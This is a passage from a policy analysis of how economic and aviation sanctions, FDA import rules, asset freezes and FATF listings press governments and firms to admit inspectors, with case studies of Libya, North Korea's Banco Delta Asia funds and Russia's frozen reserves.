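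Another weakness is that companies have less reason to cooperate with checks when they can be listed on other grounds. BIS put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List in December 2022, citing the risk that it would supply Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the list. It did not cite a missed check. BIS may have been right about the risk, but other Chinese companies would learn from the case that passing a check removes only one of several reasons for listing them.

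It is unclear whether officials still apply the deadlines. BIS's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* explains both lists as they stand in 2026 but does not mention the 60-day periods. Those periods came from a memorandum, which a later official could drop without changing any regulation. The Entity List has also become part of a wider bargain with China. In June 2026, the month after President Trump's visit to Beijing, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had delayed adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the list, according to Mondaq's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce*. The report does not connect those companies with failed checks, but it shows how easily the government can delay a listing when it wants something else from the same country.

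### Food, drugs and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can get a warrant if an American food plant shuts out its inspectors, but it has no such power abroad. So in 2011 Congress required the agency to refuse entry to food from any foreign plant whose owner or government does not let FDA inspectors in.

A plant that does not permit an inspection within 24 hours of the request, even if it simply fails to reply, counts as refusing unless it has agreed another time with the FDA. In practice the agency schedules most visits in advance, and it accepts delays for good reasons such as severe weather.

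The FDA's *Refusal of Inspection by a Foreign Food Establishment or Foreign Government* (2022) describes ways a plant can obstruct an inspection without openly refusing it. A manager might send the workers home and claim that the plant is not producing anything, leave the inspector in a conference room for hours, stop the production line during the visit, supply records with relevant parts removed, or forbid photographs. The FDA treats any of these as a refusal if the owner has no reasonable explanation. Weapons inspectors have met most of these tactics, but they usually had to argue about each one with the government, whereas the FDA has told food exporters in advance how it will treat them.

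Governments can also refuse inspection, for example by denying an inspector a visa without a reasonable explanation. The FDA first warns the government of the consequences. If the refusal stands, the FDA can put each plant concerned on its "Red List", which lets border officials hold the plant's goods without examining them. If the government keeps refusing, the FDA asks whether it means to exclude inspectors from every food plant in the country. If the government says yes, the FDA can put all of the country's food plants on the list.

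To get a plant off the list, its owner has to ask for an inspection. The owner can dispute the finding in writing. Reports from private inspectors only help the FDA decide which plants to visit first. The agency warns that it may need at least a year to return, so an owner who refuses inspection and later agrees to it could still be shut out of the American market for a year or more. This delay makes the penalty for refusal heavy, but it also gives the owner less reason to reverse the decision quickly. If a government blocked the inspection, a written promise that inspectors may enter is enough for the FDA to consider removing the plant from the list.

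Under the law, if a medical device manufacturer refuses an inspection, the FDA presumes that its devices came from a factory that did not meet the required standards. Laboratory tests showing that the devices are sound do not overcome this presumption, because the standards concern how the factory makes them. FDA's *Import Alert 89-16* (2025) lists six device firms that refused inspection: three in China and one each in India, South Korea and Taiwan. Four of them were added between 2013 and 2015 and have stayed there.

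Six firms is a very small number for a worldwide industry, which might mean that the penalty deters nearly all refusals. But a decade of exclusion has not led to an inspection of the four firms with old entries, which may have gone out of business or found other customers.

The FDA keeps similar lists for food and drugs, and updated both in 2026. In an older report, FDAnews counted six Chinese drugmakers on the drug list for refusing inspection and 44 on another list for failing to meet manufacturing standards. This difference makes sense because factories lose the right to send goods freely to the United States whether they refuse an inspection or fail it, and those that admit inspectors have a chance of passing.

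A short list could also mean that the FDA rarely asks to inspect, and a penalty for refusal has no effect on plants that are never asked. *Food Safety* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the FDA had consistently missed its targets for inspecting foreign food plants. In 2019, its best year, it carried out 1,727 of the 19,200 inspections that Congress had called for, or 9 per cent, according to Food Safety Magazine. In May 2025 the agency said it would carry out more unannounced inspections abroad, but some of its staff thought the plan "comical" after the cuts to its budget.

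### Automatic and discretionary triggers

Under all three rules, an official must first decide that a refusal took place, so none of them is wholly automatic. The rules differ in what happens after that decision.

| Rule | Time allowed | Who can still hold the penalty back | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock listings | Three years of refusal, now two | Nobody, once the board has made its determinations, unless Congress changes the law | The board withdraws its determination |
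| Controlled technology | 60 days, then 60 more | The officials who grant extensions and the committee that decides on listing | A completed check, if there is no other ground for listing |
| Food imports | 24 hours, or an agreed time | FDA managers, who judge whether there was a refusal | An inspection, or a government's written consent |

An automatic penalty is more credible than a discretionary one. In 2022 Chinese officials could not persuade the SEC to overlook a third year of refusal in return for a purchase of aircraft, for example, because the law gave the SEC no choice. They could only satisfy the board or persuade Congress to change the law. A target can reasonably expect to bargain over a discretionary penalty along with everything else, and the delayed listings of 2026 suggest that this expectation is often correct.

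The drawback of an automatic rule is that it also binds the country imposing it. Removing some 200 companies from American exchanges would have hurt the Americans who owned their shares, and Congress accepted that risk before it knew how China would respond. An automatic rule can also punish people who cannot comply. BIS kept a committee in the process, which may spare a harmless laboratory whose government will not answer letters. But the committee may also spare a target that is well connected or whose government has something to offer in return.

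An automatic penalty can still give the target a long time to comply. The stock-listing law gave China three years, long enough to negotiate a protocol and test it, and made the penalty automatic after that. The FDA's 24 hours are too short for that kind of negotiation, but arranging one factory visit does not require it.

### Why these demands were easier to accept

In each of these cases, the sender asked for limited access. The audit inspectors wanted the work papers of certain accounting firms, the export officers wanted to see particular goods and their users, and the FDA wanted to inspect a factory that sold to Americans. Letting them in could be embarrassing or expose a trade secret, but it did not endanger a ruler's life, whereas Saddam Hussein had reason to fear for his when inspectors asked to enter his palaces.

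The sender could also check with fairly little effort whether the target had complied. Even the unusually thorough test in Hong Kong took about 30 people and nine weeks. Proving that a whole country has no hidden weapons programme takes far longer, and the target may remain under sanctions because the question is never settled.

The United States applied these penalties in places it controlled. It could stop a shipment of food at an American port without another country's customs officers, and close the New York Stock Exchange to a company without another country's vote. Export controls are the weakest of the three in this respect, because a buyer can try to obtain American goods through a dealer in a third country. Targets also knew what they had to do to end the penalty, though this was only partly true of the Entity List.

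Threatening to cut off market access works only if the target wants that access. A Chinese company that has moved its listing to Hong Kong has no U.S. listing for the SEC to threaten, and a device maker that sells nothing in the United States loses no sales there by staying on the Red List. Using the threat may also weaken it in future. When BIS first proposed punishing buyers for obstructing checks, a commenter warned that foreign companies might try harder to "design out U.S. products". A buyer that succeeds no longer has to admit American inspectors, and the United States loses both the sale and its means of finding out what the buyer is doing.

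## Aircraft bans

Governments can restrict another country's aviation in three ways. They can close their airspace and airports to its aircraft, or deny it aircraft, spare parts, maintenance and insurance. They can also bar its airlines because its regulator does not supervise them properly. The last is formally a safety rule, but it may have the same effect as a sanction on an airline that loses its routes.

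These measures work because an aircraft still depends on other countries after it is sold. An airliner may fly for 25 years or more, and throughout that time it needs approved parts, a valid certificate of airworthiness and insurance. On international routes it has to land in other countries, where officials can examine or seize it. The countries that make aircraft therefore keep some control over them for decades, whereas a computer chip keeps working without the seller's support.

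The UN Security Council imposed a flight ban on Libya from 1992 to 1999 for a reason other than weapons inspections. Libya opened its weapons sites to inspectors in 2003, and people often cite this as a success for sanctions.

### Libya and the Lockerbie suspects

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people in the air and on the ground. Another bomb brought down a French airliner over Niger the following September. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the Lockerbie bombing. Jentleson and Whytock's *Who "Won" Libya* reports that the two governments demanded that Libya surrender the suspects for trial, accept responsibility, pay compensation, renounce terrorism, disclose what it knew, and give full access to witnesses and evidence. They wanted this access for a criminal investigation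 and did not ask to inspect Libya's weapons sites.

The Security Council first urged Libya to respond in Resolution 731 of January 1992, but imposed no penalty. According to Hurd's *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism* (2005), the vote was unanimous because the sponsors had waited a month for Cuba and Yemen to leave the Council. Libya did not hand over the suspects, and on 31 March the Council adopted sanctions by ten votes to none, with China and four others abstaining.

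The UN Security Council's Resolution 748 (1992) combined a flight ban with a ban on aircraft parts and services. From 15 April, every state had to stop aircraft, whether Libyan or foreign, from taking off, landing or passing overhead on the way to or from Libya, unless a Council committee had approved the flight on humanitarian grounds. States also had to prevent their citizens from supplying aircraft or components to Libya, servicing its aircraft, certifying them as airworthy, selling new insurance for them or paying new claims on existing policies.

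The sanctions applied until the Council decided that Libya had complied, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place by vetoing that decision.

In November 1993 the UN Security Council tightened its sanctions on Libya by eleven votes to none, with four abstentions. Resolution 883 barred foreigners from training Libyan pilots, servicing aircraft inside Libya and supplying its airfields, except with emergency and air traffic control equipment. It also froze some Libyan funds abroad and banned certain equipment for the oil industry. Libya could still sell its oil, the trade that mattered most to the government.

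Libya's exports fell by 11 per cent in 1992 and 24 per cent in 1993, and Jentleson and Whytock report that output shrank by 30 per cent in 1993. They blame falling oil prices and Qaddafi's economic mismanagement as well as the sanctions, and the flight ban probably accounts for little of the decline. Hurd calls the ban an inconvenience whose main effect was to mark Libya as an outlaw.

### African governments defy the ban

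Most states respected the flight ban at first, including some that disliked it. Libya then began testing it by flying pilgrims to Saudi Arabia. After one such flight in April 1996, the Council declared a "clear violation" and said it would review the matter if there were more (vLex, *Security Council says flight of Libyan aircraft to Jeddah a clear violation*, 1996). More flights followed, with the United States accusing Niger and Nigeria of unauthorised flights in 1997 and two Italian aircraft reportedly arriving in April 1998.

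In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which represented the continent's governments, decided that from September its members could ignore the ban. That September, aircraft from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic flew to Tripoli for the anniversary of Qaddafi's revolution.

Hurd found no evidence that these flights carried significant amounts of banned goods. They were useful to Libya as publicity. Libyan officials thanked every government that broke the ban, and once claimed that a visit by Egypt's president had violated it, though the Council had approved the visit in advance. But they kept quiet about Libya's own smuggling. American officials sometimes ignored violations because a formal complaint might have won Libya more sympathy.

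By then the sanctions had become a problem for the governments that had proposed them. If half a continent could ignore the Security Council without consequences, the Council's next sanctions would be harder to enforce. Canada's ambassador warned that the Council could not lead without followers. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, thought the Americans and British had made themselves "the stubborn negative ones" by rejecting every Libyan offer.

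On 25 August 1998 the two governments proposed a trial in the Netherlands, under Scottish law and before Scottish judges. Two days later the Council adopted Resolution 1192, in which it promised to suspend the sanctions once the suspects arrived and Libya had satisfied French investigators about the other bombing, according to SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Libya*. Qaddafi still feared that prosecutors would use the trial against him. Annan assured him in writing that they would question the suspects only about matters related to the trial and would not use the men to undermine his government. The suspects landed in the Netherlands on 5 April 1999, and the sanctions were suspended. In 2001 the court convicted one and acquitted the other.

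The sanctions got the suspects into court, but on terms that Libya had been offering for years. Qaddafi had suggested a neutral country in March 1992, just before the Council voted for sanctions, and a Scottish court in The Hague in 1994. American and British officials called the second idea a "nonstarter". He may have made these offers only because of the sanctions, or the prospect of them, and may have backed out if anyone had accepted, but no one did. By 1999 Libya had less to lose by complying, because the questioning now had limits, so C in the rule given earlier had fallen. The value of p had fallen too, because governments were breaking the ban openly.

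### The weapons programmes, 1995 to 2003

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required Libya to declare its nuclear work to the IAEA. Libyan officials later told the agency that in July 1995, three years into the flight ban, they had decided to revive the nuclear programme. They bought centrifuges from the network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's weapons work. The UN sanctions evidently did not persuade Libya to abandon the programme or cut off its supplies.

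American and Libyan officials began secret talks in May 1999, a month after the suspects arrived in the Netherlands. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that Libya offered at the first meeting to end its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. By October it had also offered to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept its inspections. The Americans put this off because their intelligence reports showed no urgent danger and the families of the Lockerbie victims wanted that case settled first.

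Libya kept buying, ordering 10,000 advanced centrifuges in 2000, and around the end of 2001 Khan supplied a design for a nuclear bomb. The talks, which the Americans had suspended during the 2000 election campaign, resumed in October 2001. The following year Tony Blair, Britain's prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi that a deal on weapons would bring normal relations. By March 2003, according to a British diplomat, the Libyans were ready "to deal for real". In August they agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families, and the Council then formally ended the UN sanctions.

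In October 2003 the United States and its allies stopped a ship, the BBC China, at the Italian port of Taranto and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Soon after, Libya let American and British technical teams into its laboratories, weapons sites and military factories. On 19 December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes and accept international inspection. The first teams found more nuclear work than they had expected and large amounts of chemical agent, but no sign of an offensive biological programme.

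### What changed Qaddafi's mind

American officials gave much of the credit to the invasion of Iraq. Vice President Cheney pointed out that Qaddafi came forward days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. The capture can't have been decisive, because the technical teams had already visited Libya by then. The invasion is a more plausible cause, because Libya became serious about giving up its weapons in March 2003, just before American troops entered Iraq over weapons that Saddam was thought to have.

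Earlier threats of force had only partly worked. In 1990 Libya faked a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta and suspended production there because it feared an American attack. In 1996 it stopped building another plant after a similar threat. Both times the wider programme continued. American aircraft had bombed Libya in 1986, and Libya responded with more terrorism.

Jentleson and Whytock think that force mattered but was probably not the most important factor. They emphasise the United States' assurance that it wanted Libya to change its policy and would leave its government alone. Libyan negotiators asked for this assurance at every stage, including the last, which is good evidence that they cared about it. They also cite the 1999 offer to show that Libya was willing to disarm long before the Iraq war. This evidence is weaker, because Indyk had an interest in showing that his talks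 had succeeded, and Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges the year after the offer, so it was at best keeping open the options of disarming and of building weapons.

The flight ban cannot have pressed Libya into opening its sites in 2003, because the UN sanctions had by then been suspended for more than four years. The United States still had its own sanctions, and these hurt the oil industry as a parts ban hurts an airline, because American companies had built much of the equipment in Libya's oilfields. "We've had to go to junkyards to recondition discarded parts," the head of Libya's National Oil Corporation said in 1999. Higher oil prices then doubled the country's oil income to almost $12 billion a year, so Libya was not desperate. But it needed American technology to get more out of its old fields, and it expected higher bids for new ones if American companies could compete.

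The American sanctions probably gave Qaddafi his main reason to want a deal, and the assurances made a deal look safe, but neither explains why he opened the sites that autumn. The seizure at Taranto is a better explanation, because it showed him how much the Americans and British already knew. Once they had the centrifuge parts, he had less to lose by letting inspectors see the rest. Fear of invasion may also have hurried him, though nobody can say by how much.

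The United States kept its side of the bargain, though slowly. It lifted most of its remaining sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 30 June 2006, according to Schwartz, a State Department lawyer. But in 2011, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. North Korea has since cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

### Airlines whose regulators fail inspection

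Safety bans are more closely connected with inspection. The European Union has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006, and the European Commission decides which airlines are on it after hearing aviation experts from the member states. The experts normally meet two or three times a year, according to the Commission's *EU Air Safety List*. A listed airline may not land in the EU or fly over it. The Commission can also list airlines that don't fly to Europe, to warn travellers (Delpero, 2026, *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why*).

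Refusing inspection counts against an airline but does not automatically lead to a ban. Under the regulation that created the EU's list of banned airlines, the Commission considers whether the airline answers safety inquiries openly and promptly, and whether the government that licensed it cooperates. An airline can therefore be penalized for its government's conduct, as Chinese companies nearly were for their government's refusal to let American inspectors see audit papers.

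In June 2026 the EU Air Safety List had 154 banned airlines, 126 of them banned because the authorities in 16 countries did not supervise airlines adequately, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). When the EU bans every airline from a country, it may not know all their names. Other bans apply to a single airline. The EU's aviation safety agency had doubts about Air Tanzania and refused it the permit that foreign airlines need. The Commission then added it to the list in December 2024, as AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list* (2024) reported.

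A country gets its airlines off the list by convincing the Commission and the experts that its supervision has improved. All of Kyrgyzstan's airlines were on the first list in 2006 and stayed there until June 2026. Its regulator had recently suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026). That is a real reform, and the ban seems to have prompted it. But for most of those 20 years, Kyrgyz airlines could fly to other countries and could evidently bear losing access to Europe.

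An airline on the list may also lose passengers elsewhere. In an EU survey, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. But only 12 per cent check the list before they fly, so many would not know their airline was on it. In the same survey, 75 per cent said they trust the EU to update the list on safety grounds, without political or economic influence. That reputation helps when the Commission asks a foreign regulator to reform, because the regulator can comply without appearing to give in to a political demand.

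The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether a foreign aviation authority itself meets international standards, and places the country in one of two categories. If the authority fails, the country's airlines can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those airlines' flights under American flight numbers. A country whose airlines have never flown to the United States must pass before they can start, so they cannot fly there if its government refuses the assessment.

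The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023, after Mexico changed its aviation law. The penalty was milder than the EU's because Mexican airlines could keep their existing routes. But the United States was by far their most important foreign market, and American competitors could grow at their expense while the lower rating lasted. The contrast with Kyrgyzstan suggests that the value of the market matters more than the severity of the ban, although two countries are too few to prove this and Mexico's regulator had fewer problems to fix.

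Under both systems, governments want the inspectors to come, which is seldom true of weapons inspections. Kyrgyzstan and Mexico could not regain what they had lost until outsiders had examined and approved their regulators. However, a ban protects European passengers from badly maintained aircraft as soon as it takes effect, while people in the banned country may have to keep flying in them for years.

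### Russia keeps the aircraft

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and banned the sale of aircraft and parts to Russia, along with maintenance and insurance. The EU also gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts with Russian airlines. These sanctions were meant to punish Russia for the invasion and weaken its economy, so Russia could not have ended them by admitting inspectors.

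Foreign leasing companies owned hundreds of the airliners that Russian airlines flew. They asked for the aircraft back, but in March 2022 Russia passed a law that let its airlines put the aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them. The leasing companies had little control over aircraft that were in Russia, and they never got most of them back.

Many of these aircraft were on Bermuda's register, which made Bermuda's regulator responsible for their safety. On 12 March 2022 the regulator suspended their airworthiness certificates, saying that sanctions prevented it from supervising them properly. In April the EU put 21 Russian airlines on its safety list because Russia was letting them fly foreign-owned aircraft without valid certificates, Travel Tomorrow reported. The sanctions thus reduced outside inspection of Russian aircraft, because foreign officials who had checked them before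 the war could no longer do so.

The aircraft kept flying because Russia is large enough to use them on domestic routes. A jet that flies only between Moscow and Novosibirsk never lands where its owner can seize it, and a Russian certificate is enough for the trip. The jets could still be seized abroad, so Russian airlines had to choose their destinations carefully. Some airlines preferred to settle with the owners. In 2023 AerCap, an Irish leasing company, accepted payment through a Russian insurer for 17 jets that Aeroflot had kept, which ended AerCap's claim to them.

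Spare parts were a more lasting problem for Russian airlines. They took some from grounded aircraft and bought others through dealers in countries that had not joined the sanctions, including Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China. American prosecutors also caught exporters in Kansas who had sent aircraft electronics to Russia through third countries under false descriptions. A small, valuable part is easy to hide in ordinary trade, and the dealer can charge extra for the risk. But an airline cannot easily buy the manufacturer's engineering support this way, or proof that a part is genuine and has a known history. The parts ban therefore made Russian flying more expensive and harder to check, but did not stop it.

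## Asset freezes and exclusion from banking

An asset freeze reaches only property that the sanctioning state's own banks and brokers control. This can include a lot of money, because governments and companies that trade abroad have to keep some of their funds there. Western governments could freeze about half of the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion because that half was in Western financial institutions. Russian airlines could keep foreign aircraft because the aircraft were in Russia.

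### What a freeze does

An asset freeze stops owners from using their property but does not transfer ownership. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers these freezes. Once it lists a person or company, an American bank that holds their money must block all withdrawals and transfers and report the account within ten business days, according to OFAC. Because the government does not take the money, it can still offer to release it.

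The freeze also extends to companies that appear on no list. Under its 50 Percent Rule, OFAC treats a company as frozen if listed persons together own at least half of it, directly or through other companies that are themselves at least half-owned by listed persons. Suppose a listed general owns 50 per cent of a holding company, which owns 50 per cent of a shipping line. The shipping line is frozen, although the general's economic share in it is only a quarter. If he owned 49 per cent of the holding company and no other listed person had a stake in either company, neither would be frozen. If the holding company were American, it would still have to freeze any of his property that it held, such as unpaid dividends.

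OFAC's *Blocked account; blocked property*, part of the Venezuela sanctions regulations, forbids any payment or withdrawal from a frozen account without a licence. A general licence permits a class of transactions, such as food shipments, for anyone who meets its terms, while a specific licence permits one applicant's transaction. Licences also let a sanctioning government offer relief in small steps. For example, the government could release one payment after each visit by inspectors.

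### How American sanctions reach foreign banks

Most banks outside the United States move dollars through accounts at American banks, called correspondent accounts. When a Turkish importer pays an Indonesian mine in dollars, the Turkish bank's correspondent in New York debits its account and sends the sum to the Indonesian bank's correspondent through an American clearing system. The American banks must stop the payment if either the importer or the mine is under sanctions, even though neither has dealt with an American. Foreign banks that hide the names of such customers break American law. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for doing so.

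A bank can avoid clearing payments through New York by making them in euros or yuan, but secondary sanctions are meant to deter that too. The United States threatens to close the correspondent accounts of any foreign bank that deals with the target, whatever the currency. Even if the bank is obeying its own country's law, it has to choose between the target's business and access to dollars.

Banks often give up more business than the sanctions require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank earns $2 million a year from lawful customers in a risky country and $500 million from business that depends on its New York account. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a mistake with one of those customers will make it lose the account, the expected loss is $5 million, so it does better to drop them all. The political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote a book on financial blacklists, found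 that banks in some emerging economies "over comply" with international rules, whatever their own governments do, because they fear losing access to foreign banks.

This caution makes sanctions stronger but also harder to reverse, because a government that lifts its restrictions can't make banks take back their former customers. Morse points out that companies stayed away from Iran after governments had eased sanctions. A target that has seen this will lower its estimate of r, the chance that opening up ends its losses, even if it trusts the sender completely.

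### Banco Delta Asia, 2005–07

North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, as the Agreed Framework was collapsing, and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. China then hosted talks with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. On 15 September 2005, during those talks, the American government accused Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in the Chinese territory of Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Stuart Levey, a U.S. Treasury under secretary, called the bank a "willing pawn".

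The Treasury acted under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets it name a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern" and order American banks to close that bank's correspondent accounts. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network explains that such a finding also warns banks worldwide. This finding concerned financial crime and included no demand for inspections.

In 2005 FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury, proposed barring American banks from holding accounts for Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau. The ban had no legal force until FinCEN issued the final rule in March 2007, but by then depositors had rushed to withdraw their money. The Macau authorities, rather than the United States, took control of the bank, replaced its managers and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Banks elsewhere, including in China, began to refuse North Korean business, and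 American officials counted about two dozen that had reduced or ended their dealings. Losing these banking services probably hurt North Korea more than losing the $25 million.

On 19 September 2005, four days after the accusation, North Korea promised in the talks to give up its nuclear programmes and return to IAEA safeguards. By the end of the year it was refusing to continue the talks until it got its money back. It tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear weapon on 9 October. No inspectors were in the country during this time.

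In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors within 60 days, in return for fuel oil. The United States promised separately to settle the bank dispute. It did so through the March rule, which cut the bank off from the American financial system but also closed the investigation, leaving Macau free to release the deposits. North Korea wanted the money sent through a bank, and for months no bank would handle it, even with American encouragement. The April deadline passed with the reactor still running. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York moved the funds to Russia's central bank, which passed them to a Russian commercial bank. The inspectors arrived at Yongbyon on 14 July and soon confirmed the shutdown.

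The release of the money was the immediate cause of the inspectors' return. North Korea had made it a condition, waited for the transfer to go through, and then acted within weeks. The freeze deserves some credit, because it gave the Americans money they could later release. But North Korea had promised to accept inspectors in the same week the dispute began. That promise was vague, and the next day North Korea said it wanted a light-water reactor first, so inspectors might not have come sooner without the freeze. At most, the freeze secured limited access after two years in which North Korea tested a bomb. Other things had also changed, including China's support for UN sanctions after the test and Washington's greater willingness to negotiate directly.

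The access lasted 21 months. The IAEA monitored the closed plants, and American specialists helped to disable some equipment. North Korea handed over operating records but would not agree to the sampling outsiders needed to check how much plutonium it had made, the same problem the agency had faced in 1992. The talks broke down over sampling in December 2008. In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch, North Korea expelled the inspectors again, and it tested a second weapon the following month. It later found ways to get money that depended less on banks, such as stealing cryptocurrency.

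Banco Delta Asia waited much longer for relief. Its lawyers, Jones Day, argued that the remaining concern had no basis because the managers replaced in October 2005 would not return. FinCEN did not withdraw its finding until 2020, in its *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL (BDA)*.

### Russia's central bank reserves

In 2022 Western governments immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves over the war in Ukraine, the largest asset freeze in history. Russia could not end the freeze by admitting inspectors, but the case is relevant here because it affects the promise of sanctions relief. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. Euroclear had €204 billion of Russian assets at the end of September 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues,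 costing Euroclear hundreds of millions* (2026).

The European Union first imposed the freeze under its ordinary sanctions law, which required members to renew it unanimously every six months, so any one government could have ended it by voting no. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite under Article 122, a treaty provision for economic emergencies that needs only a qualified majority. Governments usually defend such a freeze under international law as a countermeasure, a normally unlawful step that a state may take in response to another state's breach of international law. Countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and a freeze is much easier to reverse than confiscation.

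The EU has used the income from the reserves without confiscating the reserves themselves. As bonds matured, Euroclear reinvested the cash. Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026) gives yearly figures that add up to about €21 billion of interest since the start of 2022. Euroclear has passed about €8 billion to the EU for Ukraine. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed borrowing the cash itself for a "reparations loan" to Ukraine. Russia's central bank replied that even indirect use of the money would violate the immunity of state property, as Real.gr's *Η κεντρική τράπεζα Ρωσίας προσφεύγει στη δικαιοσύνη* reported. EU leaders decided to borrow on the markets instead, but reserved the right to use the Russian assets later. As of October 2026, officials still considered this an option, though the least desired one.

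Russia has contested the freeze in court. In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay 18.17 trillion roubles, roughly the value of the frozen reserves, and Euroclear has since lost two appeals in Russia. Russia's central bank is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the regulation that it says lets the EU finance Ukraine from the bank's assets, according to *Rusya Merkez Bankası* (2026) by Sputnik Türkiye, a Russian state outlet. Euroclear says the reserves will stay frozen.

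Making the freeze indefinite should make a bargain more attractive to Russia. Under the old rule, Russia could hope that one friendly government would let the freeze lapse and that it would get its reserves back without changing anything. The indefinite freeze removed most of that hope. Threatening to spend the money makes a bargain less attractive, because Russia may comply and find that there is nothing left to return, so r in the rule given earlier falls towards zero. A threat of confiscation could still put pressure on a target that believes compliance will prevent it, but the sender permanently loses that means of pressure once it spends the money.

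The EU's conditions add to the problem, because it says the reserves will stay immobilised until Russia ends the war and compensates Ukraine. In February 2025 the World Bank and its partners estimated the cost of rebuilding Ukraine at $524 billion, more than twice the Russian reserves held at Euroclear. If Russia had to pay anything close to that, recovering its reserves would not be worth the price. The EU may have good reasons to demand compensation, but a sender that wants inspectors admitted would have to ask for much less.

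### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of 39 members, nearly all of them governments, that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It sends experts to examine a country's laws and how well officials apply them, then publishes the results and names the countries that fall short. It cannot freeze assets, and banks decide for themselves how to respond to its findings.

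FATF can review a country for doing badly in its evaluation or for resisting the process. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains that it reviews any country that does not take part in one of its regional bodies or does not allow prompt publication of its evaluation. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it. Since FATF (2024) revised its criteria, it has given priority to its own members, rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It now generally leaves the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and expects that this could halve the number of poorly resourced countries on its lists.

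The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries that promise to carry out an agreed plan on its grey list. Its black list is for more serious cases, including governments that do not cooperate. For the worst of these, FATF calls on its members to take countermeasures, such as restricting financial dealings. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), published in June, lists 22 countries and territories on the grey list. In October FATF removed four and added none, while Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the black list, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026).

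FATF inspects a country before removing it from the grey list. It listed Côte d'Ivoire in October 2024, and the government improved its supervision of banks and prosecuted more money launderers. In June 2026 FATF judged that the country had substantially completed its plan and approved a visit to verify this. It removed Côte d'Ivoire on 30 October, as allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) reported. As with the aviation safety lists, a government that wants to be removed has good reason to welcome inspectors.

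### What listing costs, and what it changes

Economists disagree about how much a country loses when FATF puts it on the grey list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used lasso, a statistical method that picks out the relevant variables from a long list, to account for other things that might move capital, such as American interest rates. They estimated that listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average.

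A newer estimate is far smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, tried to separate the effect of publishing the list from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. They found that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion. Inflows recover only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country is removed from the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

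Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), however, reported results in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* that cast doubt on whether markets punish countries for being listed. Banks can buy risk profiles of individual customers, so a list of countries may add little to what they know. According to fDi Intelligence, the United Arab Emirates attracted a record number of foreign investment projects despite its time on the grey list. The losses Lagarda and Verastegui found were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital, which may reconcile some of this evidence. The smaller estimate is safer to use for an average country because it accounts more carefully for what investors already knew, but a particular country could lose much more or nothing.

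The effect on legislation looks clearer. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. In a later talk, Morse said that after five years almost all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking acted fastest. In the Philippines, where many families live partly on money sent from abroad, the companies that handle those payments pressed the government to change its policy.

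Comparing listed countries with unlisted ones may overstate what the financial threat achieved, because the two groups differed from the start and FATF told the listed countries exactly which laws to pass. Passing a law is also easier than enforcing it. FATF now tries to measure enforcement as well, but Morse notes that experts disagree on how to do it.

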